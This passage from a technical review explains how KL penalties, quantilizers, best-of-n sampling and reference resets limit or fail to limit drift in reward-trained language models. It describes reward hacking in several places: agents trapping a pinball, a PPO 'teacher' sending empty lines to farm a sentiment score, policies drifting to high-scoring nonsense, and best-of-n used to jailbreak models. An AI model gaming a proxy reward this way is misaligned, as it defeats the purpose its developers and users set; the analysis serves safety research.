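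The assumption that c is never negative means that the proxy reward may overrate an output but never underrate one. Carey divides true performance into the explicit reward and a hidden remainder that the designers convey only through demonstrations. If the remainder can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrations may look safe on average because the hidden benefits of some actions cancel the hidden harms of others, and selecting among those actions can keep the harms while discarding the benefits.

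Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a game of video pinball, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning agents gamed the reward in all three tasks and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball.

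MIRI lists repeated decisions among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chose each of 20 tokens separately, the cap on the whole answer would be 10^20, which is no protection. Choosing among whole answers keeps the cap at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly.) This algorithm is less helpful for a language model, because the number of possible partial texts grows exponentially with their length.

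### Best-of-n as capped selection

Best-of-n is a practical method similar to the quantilizer. The developer draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. An output can be chosen only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under the reference. The cap is therefore n, compared with 1/q for the quantilizer. The same cap applies to any set of outputs, such as all those that would cause a particular harm.

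The exact distribution is easy to write down too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give it for outputs with distinct rewards:

P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Here F(y) is the probability that a single draw from the reference scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the three-answer example with reference A, best-of-10 sampling selects the good answer with probability 0.99^10 − 0.70^10, or about 88%. The table compares best-of-10 with a quantilizer and the tilted distribution.

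| | Reference A | Tilted, β = 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 53.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Good | 29% | 36.8% | 90% | 87.6% |
| Nonsense | 1% | 9.4% | 10% | 9.6% |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 1.09 |

All three methods give nonsense about a tenth of the time, but best-of-10 is about seven times as far from the reference as the tilted distribution and gives the good answer far more often. Best-of-10 and the quantilizer use only the order of the rewards, so their results would stay the same if the reward model scored the nonsense 60 instead of 6. The tilted distribution would then produce almost nothing but nonsense. Using only the order does not make up for a bad reference, however. With reference B, which gives nonsense 10% of the time, best-of-10 gives it 65% of the time and the quantilizer always gives it.

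The KL divergence of best-of-n also has a limit. Replace each output by its rank u, a number between 0 and 1 that says what share of the reference's outputs it beats. A draw from the reference has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of n such ranks has density n·u^(n−1), and its log averages −1/n, so its divergence from the uniform distribution is

log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

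Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. Each output covers a range of ranks, and merging ranks can only reduce a KL divergence. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence from the reference never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice, as is usual for long answers.

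Judged by the reward used for selection, best-of-n beats a single draw from the reference at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100. Going from 10 to 100 therefore adds eight percentage points to the maximum win rate but raises the cap on harm tenfold.

### What 3.6 nats can buy

Suppose the reference produces a harmful output once in a million answers, and the reward model wrongly ranks that output above everything else. Best-of-100 will select it whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which happens just under once in 10,000 runs. The KL divergence of best-of-100 from the reference is at most log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

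Now take an arbitrary policy with the same 3.6 nats to spend. It could cause the harm with probability p and otherwise copy the reference. If h is the reference's probability of harm, the divergence is

p · log(p/h) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − h) )

With h at one in a million, this comes to 3.6 nats when p is about 0.31, so the policy causes the harm roughly 30% of the time, over 3,000 times as often as best-of-100. A developer who monitored only the KL divergence could not tell the two policies apart.

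The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase in the harm's probability. If the reference causes the harm one time in a million, a policy that causes it every time can have a divergence of only log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Making the harm rarer under the reference therefore helps very little. For a limit of 3.6 nats to guarantee on its own that the policy causes harm less than 1% of the time, the reference's probability of harm would have to be below about 10^−159.

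This policy is plausible. It is exactly the tilted distribution for a reward that scores the harmful output about 13β above all the others, which it scores equally. Reward models with heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme mistakes are not especially rare, can produce gaps of this size. A bounded reward, however, restores a cap on how much the tilt can multiply any output's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cap is exp(1/β). Keeping it as low as the cap for best-of-100 requires a β of at least 0.22. At β = 0.05 the cap is about 485 million, which is high enough for a one-in-a-million harm to become nearly certain.

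The safety of best-of-n depends on n. Beirami and colleagues mention that others have used it as an effective way to jailbreak models, which means getting them to produce what they were trained to refuse. If a model produces a harmful output once in a million draws, an attacker who draws a million outputs and keeps the most harmful one will get such an output about 63% of the time.

### Softer selection

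Best-of-n always picks the output with the top score, and so the reward model's worst overestimate among the draws. Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs but picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(reward/β). Suppose ten draws from reference A yield nine plain answers and one nonsensical answer that scores highest. Ordinary best-of-10 picks the nonsensical answer. With β = 2, the soft version gives that answer a weight of about 12 and the plain answers a combined weight of 9, so it picks the nonsensical answer 58% of the time. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) notes that soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

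With a finite n, soft selection also keeps the cap of n, because the output must still be one of the draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study how much true reward soft selection loses compared with the tilted distribution. They find, in theory and in experiments, that softening reduces over-optimisation of the proxy, especially when the proxy is poor. Softening protects less against a huge scoring error. If a harmful output scores 13β above the other draws, its weight is about 440,000 times that of any other draw, and soft selection will pick it almost as reliably as ordinary best-of-n.

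*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews another variant, which adds the reference's log-probability of each output to that output's reward and chooses the output with the highest total. This penalises outputs that are rare under the reference, even after the sampler has drawn them. Long answers are less probable than short ones, so the added term also favours brevity.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can be suboptimal in general and proposes a more cautious algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, which it proves optimal. The analysis treats the reference as a black box and uses only its coverage, roughly how much probability it gives to good answers. A reference that is safe because it outputs very little would have poor coverage, so no selection method could get many good answers from it.

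One can also choose between selecting whole answers and selecting at every token. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that approaching the tilted distribution takes exponentially more samples when one selects whole blocks of text, while selecting symbol by symbol requires a reward evaluation at every step. The paper compares the two only on computation, but selecting whole answers is safer. Selecting among four draws at each of 20 tokens can make an answer 4^20, or about a trillion, times as likely as under the reference. Quantilizers have the same problem with repeated decisions.

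### A reference that only predicts trusted people

The discussion so far has treated the reference itself as the trusted source. In practice, developers trust certain people, and the reference is a model that predicts what those people would write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to this model may not keep it close to what those people would write.

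They first point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other, but KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose the trusted people never take some harmful action, and the reference, having learned from them imperfectly, takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the reference is −log(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so by the usual measure the reference is an excellent imitation. A policy that copies the reference exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

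Training on demonstrations minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model very little for allowing something that people never do. This applies to an SFT model as much as to a base model, since both learn by predicting text. Reward training can then steer the policy towards whatever the reference mistakenly allows.

The second point concerns new situations. Cohen and colleagues use an idealised predictor based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses in which a hypothesis whose program is L bits long has a prior weight of 2^−L. They suppose that this predictor has learned from the actions of trusted people and serves as the reference for an agent that maximises some utility function. They prove in Theorem 1 that whenever an event occurs for the first time, a policy exists that gets close to the maximum utility from then on and diverges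 only slightly from the reference. The divergence is smaller when the event and the utility function can be described more briefly.

The proof takes each hypothesis about how the people behave, written as a program, and adds the clause "if this event has ever happened, maximise the utility function instead". The clause lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits, Δ, so the edited hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the original's prior weight. (Δ also includes a term, which is harder to interpret, for specifying how much utility the maximiser should aim for.) Until the event happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so observations cannot favour either one. When it happens, the edited hypotheses together hold at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's belief, so the predictor gives at least that much probability to the people suddenly becoming maximisers.

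An agent that switches to maximising therefore adds at most Δ · log 2 nats of KL divergence over the rest of its life. If the clause took 100 bits, this would be at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. Waiting adds no KL divergence, since the agent can imitate the reference until something new happens. The bound also does not depend on how safe the people were. Even if they would never have behaved like this under any circumstances, the predictor has no evidence about circumstances it has not seen.

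More data helps extremely slowly, although a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that, as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof relies on the fact that reaching a new time step is always unprecedented, and however late the current step is, some later one has a very short description, such as "ten to the power of a billion".

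That proof is less alarming for a system with a limited lifetime. The easily described dates may come long after anyone has stopped running it, and the simplest new event within a fixed period could be much more complicated. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example, since new road conditions keep appearing despite enormous datasets. The driving example seems to give a better reason than the proposition does for expecting new situations to be common.

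A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. The paper also considers total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability without taking logarithms, and proves that under such a limit only actions that maximise the flawed utility gain probability, even if the reference imitates the trusted people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any output that has zero probability under the reference. Capping each output's ratio does better, but the cap is still relative to the probability the predictor gives that output. If Δ were only 10 bits, the predictor could give the bad behaviour a probability of about one in a thousand, and best-of-100 could raise it to nearly one in ten.

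### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. They used written conversations between a teacher and a student, each 256 tokens long. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained with PPO, with Mixtral as its reference, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

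With a fixed β, either the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing, or the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers instead gave the policy a total KL budget for each conversation and built the network so that it could control how much to use on each token. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had gained much less reward than the others.

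With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty lines. The student replied with empty lines, which the classifier rated as neutral and scored 0.5, and this exchange could repeat many times before the tokens ran out. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. Once they had set the pattern of the conversation, the reference policy gave further empty lines a high probability, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The policy also used some of its budget to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher produced this pattern only some of the time.

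GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained reference to the 20-nat policy in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat policy in 85%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budget, the share of empty lines stayed about equal at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

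They argue that the policies had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student in need of reassurance. If they are right, a policy that does this is more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from, since e^10 is about 22,000, even though it stays within 10 nats of Mixtral. They acknowledge that this is a guess about the training data.

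The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can use a small KL budget to push a predictor into a simple, unhuman pattern that then sustains itself. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the result does not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophic outcome. The budget of 10 nats is also not obviously "fairly tight", as the paper calls it, since by the best-of-n formula it is the divergence of picking the best of about 60,000 draws. But Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 10 nats for continuations of only 24 tokens, so the budget isn't loose compared with actual practice.

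### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one that Cohen had developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, so a harmful action gets some probability if even one hypothesis allows it. The pessimistic imitator uses only the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

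Suppose two hypotheses are plausible. One assigns a harmful action a probability of 1% and the ordinary action 99%, and the other assigns them 0% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0% for the harmful action and 99% for the ordinary one. The remaining 1% measures the disagreement between the hypotheses, and with that probability the imitator asks a person what to do instead of acting.

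If the collection is large enough, it very probably contains the hypothesis that describes the trusted people correctly. The imitator then gives no action a higher probability than they do, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from them. Keeping the policy within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also keeps it within 10 nats of the people, which a limit from the predictor did not guarantee. The policy then can't do anything they would never do, but it could still do harm that they would do very occasionally, as in the one-in-a-million example.

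The drawback is that the agent sometimes refuses to act and asks for help instead. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests must eventually become rare. But a probability that shrank only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of steps would satisfy this and still produce thousands of requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any limit on inhuman behaviour may sacrifice some superhuman performance.

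The larger obstacle is that nobody can run the pessimistic imitator. Like Solomonoff induction, it requires a posterior over all computable hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues call a workable approximation an open question. One could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Networks trained on the same text may well share the same gaps, and an action they all wrongly allow would not be blocked.

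## The case for updating the reference during training

A fixed reference is the model as it was when reward training began. As the policy improves, the penalty applies to every change since then, including those the developers wanted.

The KL penalty can stop progress if the reference stays fixed. With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, about 22,000. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, this raises the success rate to only about 2%. If the developer then copies the trained policy into the reference and trains again, the odds rise by the same factor and the success rate reaches 99.8%.

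*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the stale reference problem. In a clear example from *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), researchers taught a model to reason in a new language by raising that language's share of the reasoning in stages. By the late stages the policy was supposed to write almost entirely in the new language, so a reference from before the change had become a poor guide. The researchers reset the reference at that point and applied a KL penalty towards the new one. Performance dropped substantially when they removed the reset and the penalty together, but the result doesn't show how much the reset alone contributed.

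### Hard and soft updates in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, add two kinds of update to DPO and call the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. A soft update happens at every step and averages the weights:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

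At each step, the reference's weights move a fraction α of the way towards the policy's. With α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and the method is ordinary DPO. If the policy's weights move by the same amount at each step, the reference settles (1 − α)/α steps behind. It trails by 99 steps with α = 0.01, and by two thirds of a step with α = 0.6, one of the better settings tested.

One reason to update the reference is specific to DPO. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, which is what usually happens in practice. The lost probability moves to other text, which can include text outside the dataset that nobody has judged.

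The loss also makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probabilities of both answers. A pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the difference in implied reward between the preferred and rejected answers. This weight is 50% at the start of training, when m is zero, and about 2% once m reaches 4. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that if both probabilities start to fall early, the gradient later becomes too small to bring them back. Copying the policy into the reference resets every m to zero and every weight to 50%. In a small artificial problem they ran with 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data, and both kinds of reference update reduced this.

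TR-DPO's gains over DPO were uneven on real tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained open Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation, and had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers on 500 test prompts. With the smallest model and soft updates, TR-DPO won 42% of the dialogue comparisons and lost 32%. Across the twelve combinations of model size, task and update type, TR-DPO did better than DPO in eight and worse in four, including both summarisation settings for the largest model.

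The results were stronger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model after supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.7% with hard updates. With Meta's own instruction-tuned version, it rose only from 40.3% to 42.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from another group's paper and replicated its set-up, so small differences in training may account for part of the gap. The update interval was 32 steps for the Llama models and 512 for the Pythia models, which suggests that developers would have to tune it for each project.

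Updating the reference and lowering β both let the policy move further from the original model. To separate the two effects, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and compared answer quality at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The methods scored about the same close to the SFT model, but further away DPO's quality declined sooner and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not reproduce TR-DPO's results, which is decent evidence that updating the reference has its own effect in DPO, though the scores came from GPT-4 on only 150 prompts.

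### Moving references in reward-based training

Long reinforcement learning runs made reference resets popular. The best-known example is ProRL (2025), a recipe for prolonged training on reasoning tasks. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), ProRL resets the reference when the reward stagnates, because by then the KL penalty has grown large enough to outweigh the reward.

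*Scaling Up RL* (2025), also about prolonged training, reports the same problem and a similar remedy. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, the running statistics of past gradients that set the size of each update. Clearing that state also changes the course of training, so any gain after a reset may not come from the new reference. The researchers kept a KL penalty because they thought the case for dropping it applied mostly to base models that had not been through supervised fine-tuning.

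In the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so each reference was used for about 205,000 answers. The KL coefficient was 0.001. Taken at face value, this means one point of reward offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of drift, so the reference can't have constrained the policy very much even between replacements.

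Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, periodically update the reference policy as part of a method they call RPG. They say this keeps a KL constraint while letting the policy move a meaningful distance from its starting checkpoint. RPG beat DAPO, a widely used relative of GRPO, by up to six percentage points on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. This gain can't be attributed to the reference updates alone, because RPG also corrects a missing weight in GRPO's KL term and limits the influence of answers sampled from an older version of the policy.

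WARP (2024) uses a moving average of the policy's weights as its reference, much like TR-DPO's soft update, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods used to train Google's Gemma 3 models. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on agents that learn games by self-play, cites work in several fields, including RLHF, in which pulling a policy towards its own moving average improved performance and stability. A moving average avoids the sudden jump of a hard reset, but with either method the reference eventually stops holding the policy near its starting point.

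The more closely the reference follows the policy, the less it restrains training. The gradient of KL(π, ρ) is zero when the two distributions coincide, so in reward-based training a reference that the developer resets to the current policy at every step has no effect. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same limit starting from an ordinary policy-gradient step, which it shows can be written as a move towards the current sampling policy tilted by its rewards. Lengthening the update interval therefore moves training from the equivalent of no penalty towards a fixed reference.

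### K rounds at β equal one round at β/K

Suppose a developer trains to convergence, copies the policy into the reference, and repeats this with the same reward. Leaving out the normalising constants, the first round ends at

π₁(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The second round uses π₁ as its reference:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

Each further round contributes another factor of exp(r(y)/β), so after K rounds

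π_K(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β)

If each round of training converges and its policy becomes the reference for the next, the policy after K rounds with the same reward is the tilted distribution for the original reference with a coefficient of β/K. Ten converged rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01.

For the three-answer example with reference A and β = 2, four rounds give these results:

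| | Plain | Good | Nonsense | Nats from this round's reference | Nats from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | – | 0 |
| Round 1 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Round 2 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 0.55 | 1.67 |
| Round 3 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 90.0% | 0.37 | 3.85 |
| Round 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 0.07 | 4.48 |

In each of the four rounds, the policy moves at most 0.55 nats from that round's reference, and the four distances add up to only 1.15 nats. But the final policy is 4.48 nats from the original reference, and its output is almost all nonsense. The divergence from the current reference is smallest in the last round, because by then the policy has little left to change, so a developer who monitored only that divergence would find the last round the most reassuring.

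Resets therefore bound drift and harm in each round but not in total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of about 0.22, the cap on harm rises from a factor of 100 after one converged round to 100 million after four, which is too high to protect against a one-in-a-million disaster.

Updating the reference causes much less drift when the reward is a reliable pass/fail check. Repeated tilting then approaches the filtered model, which is the original reference restricted to outputs that pass. The optimum therefore stays within a KL divergence of log(1/A) from the original reference after any number of rounds, where A is the original pass rate. If the checker can be fooled, the outputs that fool it also count as passes and gain probability along with the correct ones.

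Elastic Resets (2023), an older scheme described by Ackermann and colleagues, moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. It periodically replaces the policy with its own moving average, then restarts that average from the initial model. This keeps the policy tied to the initial model, unlike the resets in ProRL and DeepSeek-R1.

### Why not just lower β?

If converged resets only divide β by K, a developer could skip them and start with the smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues, who state the same equivalence, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true judge. It labelled the preference data used to train a weaker reward model, then scored the finished policies. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the strong model scored above the ones in the dataset.

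| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped GRPO a great deal in three of the four models. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resets, and neither did lowering β once the reward had stagnated. So the resets had an effect that the formula for the optimum doesn't capture.

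Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. In a run with the same Pythia model, the gradient jumped after each reset and later shrank, as did the reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries. They had to keep training well after the reward had levelled off to get this effect, so resets take many more gradient steps.

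Ackermann and colleagues did not find the advantage in every experiment. TR-DPO did about as well as DPO, a less favourable result than Gorbatovski and colleagues had found. Ackermann and colleagues guess that resets help DPO less because it has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did not improve GRPO overall and made the largest model worse. GRPO with resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary penalty.

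*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that a weak penalty towards a fixed reference has the right optimum but training may take impractically long to reach it. For a policy with one adjustable weight per answer, reward training changes each weight in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain faster than a rarer, better one. Huang and colleagues measure coverage, the average number of draws a model needs to produce a best-scoring answer. They construct a problem in which the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet training drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the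 developer asks for a policy closer to the best.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. It has to be weak if the policy is to get near the highest reward, and a weak penalty pulls back noticeably only after the best answer has all but vanished. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which keeps each target close and easy to reach. With exact rounds, the shortfall from the highest possible reward after K rounds is at most

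(β/K) · log C

The bound depends on β and K only through β/K, in line with the equivalence above. Resets instead improve the path that training takes to the final policy. For a simplified version of PPO with resets, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially, assuming that training adjusts a single layer of weights on top of fixed features.

The guarantee for inexact rounds has a strict condition. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target within 0.1 of the highest reward, the theorem requires 25 rounds, each ending within about a millionth of a nat of its tilted distribution. No real run gets that close. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may work under looser ones, but the theorem doesn't cover the runs behind DeepSeek-R1 or ProRL, which Huang and colleagues cite as similar in design. The theory also defines the "best" answers as those with the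 highest proxy reward. In the three-answer example, the nonsense answer has the highest proxy reward, so reaching it more efficiently is no benefit.

### Stopping early and retraining the reward model

Real rounds usually stop before they converge, so the total drift is smaller than β/K implies. If each of four rounds covered a quarter of the distance to its target, measured in log-odds, the policy would finish where one complete round ends. With frequent resets, however, the number of steps and the learning rate limit the drift more than β does, because the penalty has no force at the start of each round and strengthens only as the policy moves away from the reference.

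An unfinished round can also leave distortions. Suppose two answers earn the same reward and were equally common at first, but sampling chance has nearly eliminated one by the end of the round. With the original reference, the penalty would have pulled them back towards equality. After a reset, the new reference contains the imbalance, so the penalty works against correcting it.

Retraining the reward model between rounds changes the calculation more. If round k uses reward r_k, the converged result is

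π_K(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( [r₁(y) + … + r_K(y)] / β )

which is the original reference tilted by the average of the rewards, with coefficient β/K. Errors that differ from one reward model to the next partly cancel, while errors they share build up just as before.

Suppose people see the nonsense after the first round in the three-answer example and mark it down, and the retrained reward model scores it 0 for the other three rounds. The policy then ends with 75% good answers and 0.9% nonsense. One round with the corrected reward and no resets would give only 40% good answers, so the extra drift is worthwhile here. Nonsense is still about 20 times as common as it would have been if the first reward model had been right.

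Developers may do better to reset the reference after they have collected comparisons on the new policy's outputs and retrained the reward model, rather than when the reward stalls. Retraining moves the region where the reward model is valid, so the reference can reasonably move too. Resetting with the same reward model gives up protection without adding any information about what people want.

### A frozen reference that corrects the policy

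*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference's weights fixed but uses it to correct the policy's answers. The reference is given the prompt and the policy's answer, with instructions to repeat whatever is sound and fix only what is wrong. Training adds a supervised loss that makes the corrected answer more probable. The target changes with the policy because each correction starts from an answer the policy has just generated.

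A filter discards every correction from the reference that does not earn a higher reward than the policy's original answer. This removes bad edits, which become more common as the policy becomes better than the reference, and exact copies of the original answer. The reference therefore barely constrains a policy that answers well. This method takes more computation than an ordinary KL penalty because the reference has to generate an answer for each one the policy generates, rather than only score the policy's answers.

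Ma and colleagues first compared the refiner with a standard KL penalty and with no constraint, using PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming problems. With the standard penalty, the divergence from the reference soon levelled off and the reward stopped improving. With no constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, both the reward and the divergence kept rising. They then added the refiner to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Its scores on four programming benchmarks were on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than those from plain DAPO.

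The refiner gives the policy a second attempt at each problem and trains it on that attempt whenever it scores higher. This would be useful even if the policy were in no danger of collapsing, so the 30.8% shouldn't be credited entirely to a better constraint.

The filter also relies on the proxy reward. In the three-answer example, the reference might well correct the nonsense to the good answer, but the filter would reject the correction because the reward would fall from 6 to 2. The refiner can repair failures that receive a low reward, such as code that no longer runs, but not failures that receive a high one.

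## The case for dropping the reference

Instead of just updating the reference, some developers drop it entirely. Two papers from March 2025 argued for doing this when training models to reason at length about mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary when training a model for long reasoning, because the model's distribution can end up very different from its initial one. The penalty makes sense in RLHF, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began.

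Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule-based verifier removes the need for the KL penalty, which in RLHF keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference uses, and they suggest it might also improve results. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), sets β to zero. It also removes two scaling factors from GRPO, one of which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones.

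An earlier experiment supports the distinction between the two kinds of reward. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with β = 0. With the true reward, performance kept improving. With a learned reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline, as the policy produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty didn't help, because a strong one stopped learning and a weak one let performance drop. *(N,K)-Puzzle* instead restricted the policy to tokens that the reference considered fairly likely, so it still needed the reference.

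The verifier argument addresses only one of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. The penalty also keeps outputs varied and encourages qualities that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a checker that reads only the final number gives a clear derivation and a long, muddled one the same score if both reach the right answer.

### How far a reasoning model has to move

DAPO's premise that reasoning models move far from the reference holds in practice, but it isn't mathematically necessary. With a pass/fail reward, the closest policy that always passes is log(1/A) nats from the reference, where A is the reference's pass rate. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that distance is 6.9 nats, however long the answers are. With β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.007, while the reward would rise by almost a full point.

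Real policies move much further, because training also changes phrasing, layout and length, and the divergence adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens comes to 1,000 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is one point, as much as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. A coefficient that looks negligible can therefore impose a large penalty when answers are long, and this may apply to the 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1.

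Developers disagree about what the penalty does in such runs. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, says that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the penalty did limit divergence. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001 and the starting model as the reference, then ran a second stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with β at 0.001 and once with β at 0. With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly towards zero and the AIME 2024 score largely stopped improving. The team set β to zero for every released model.

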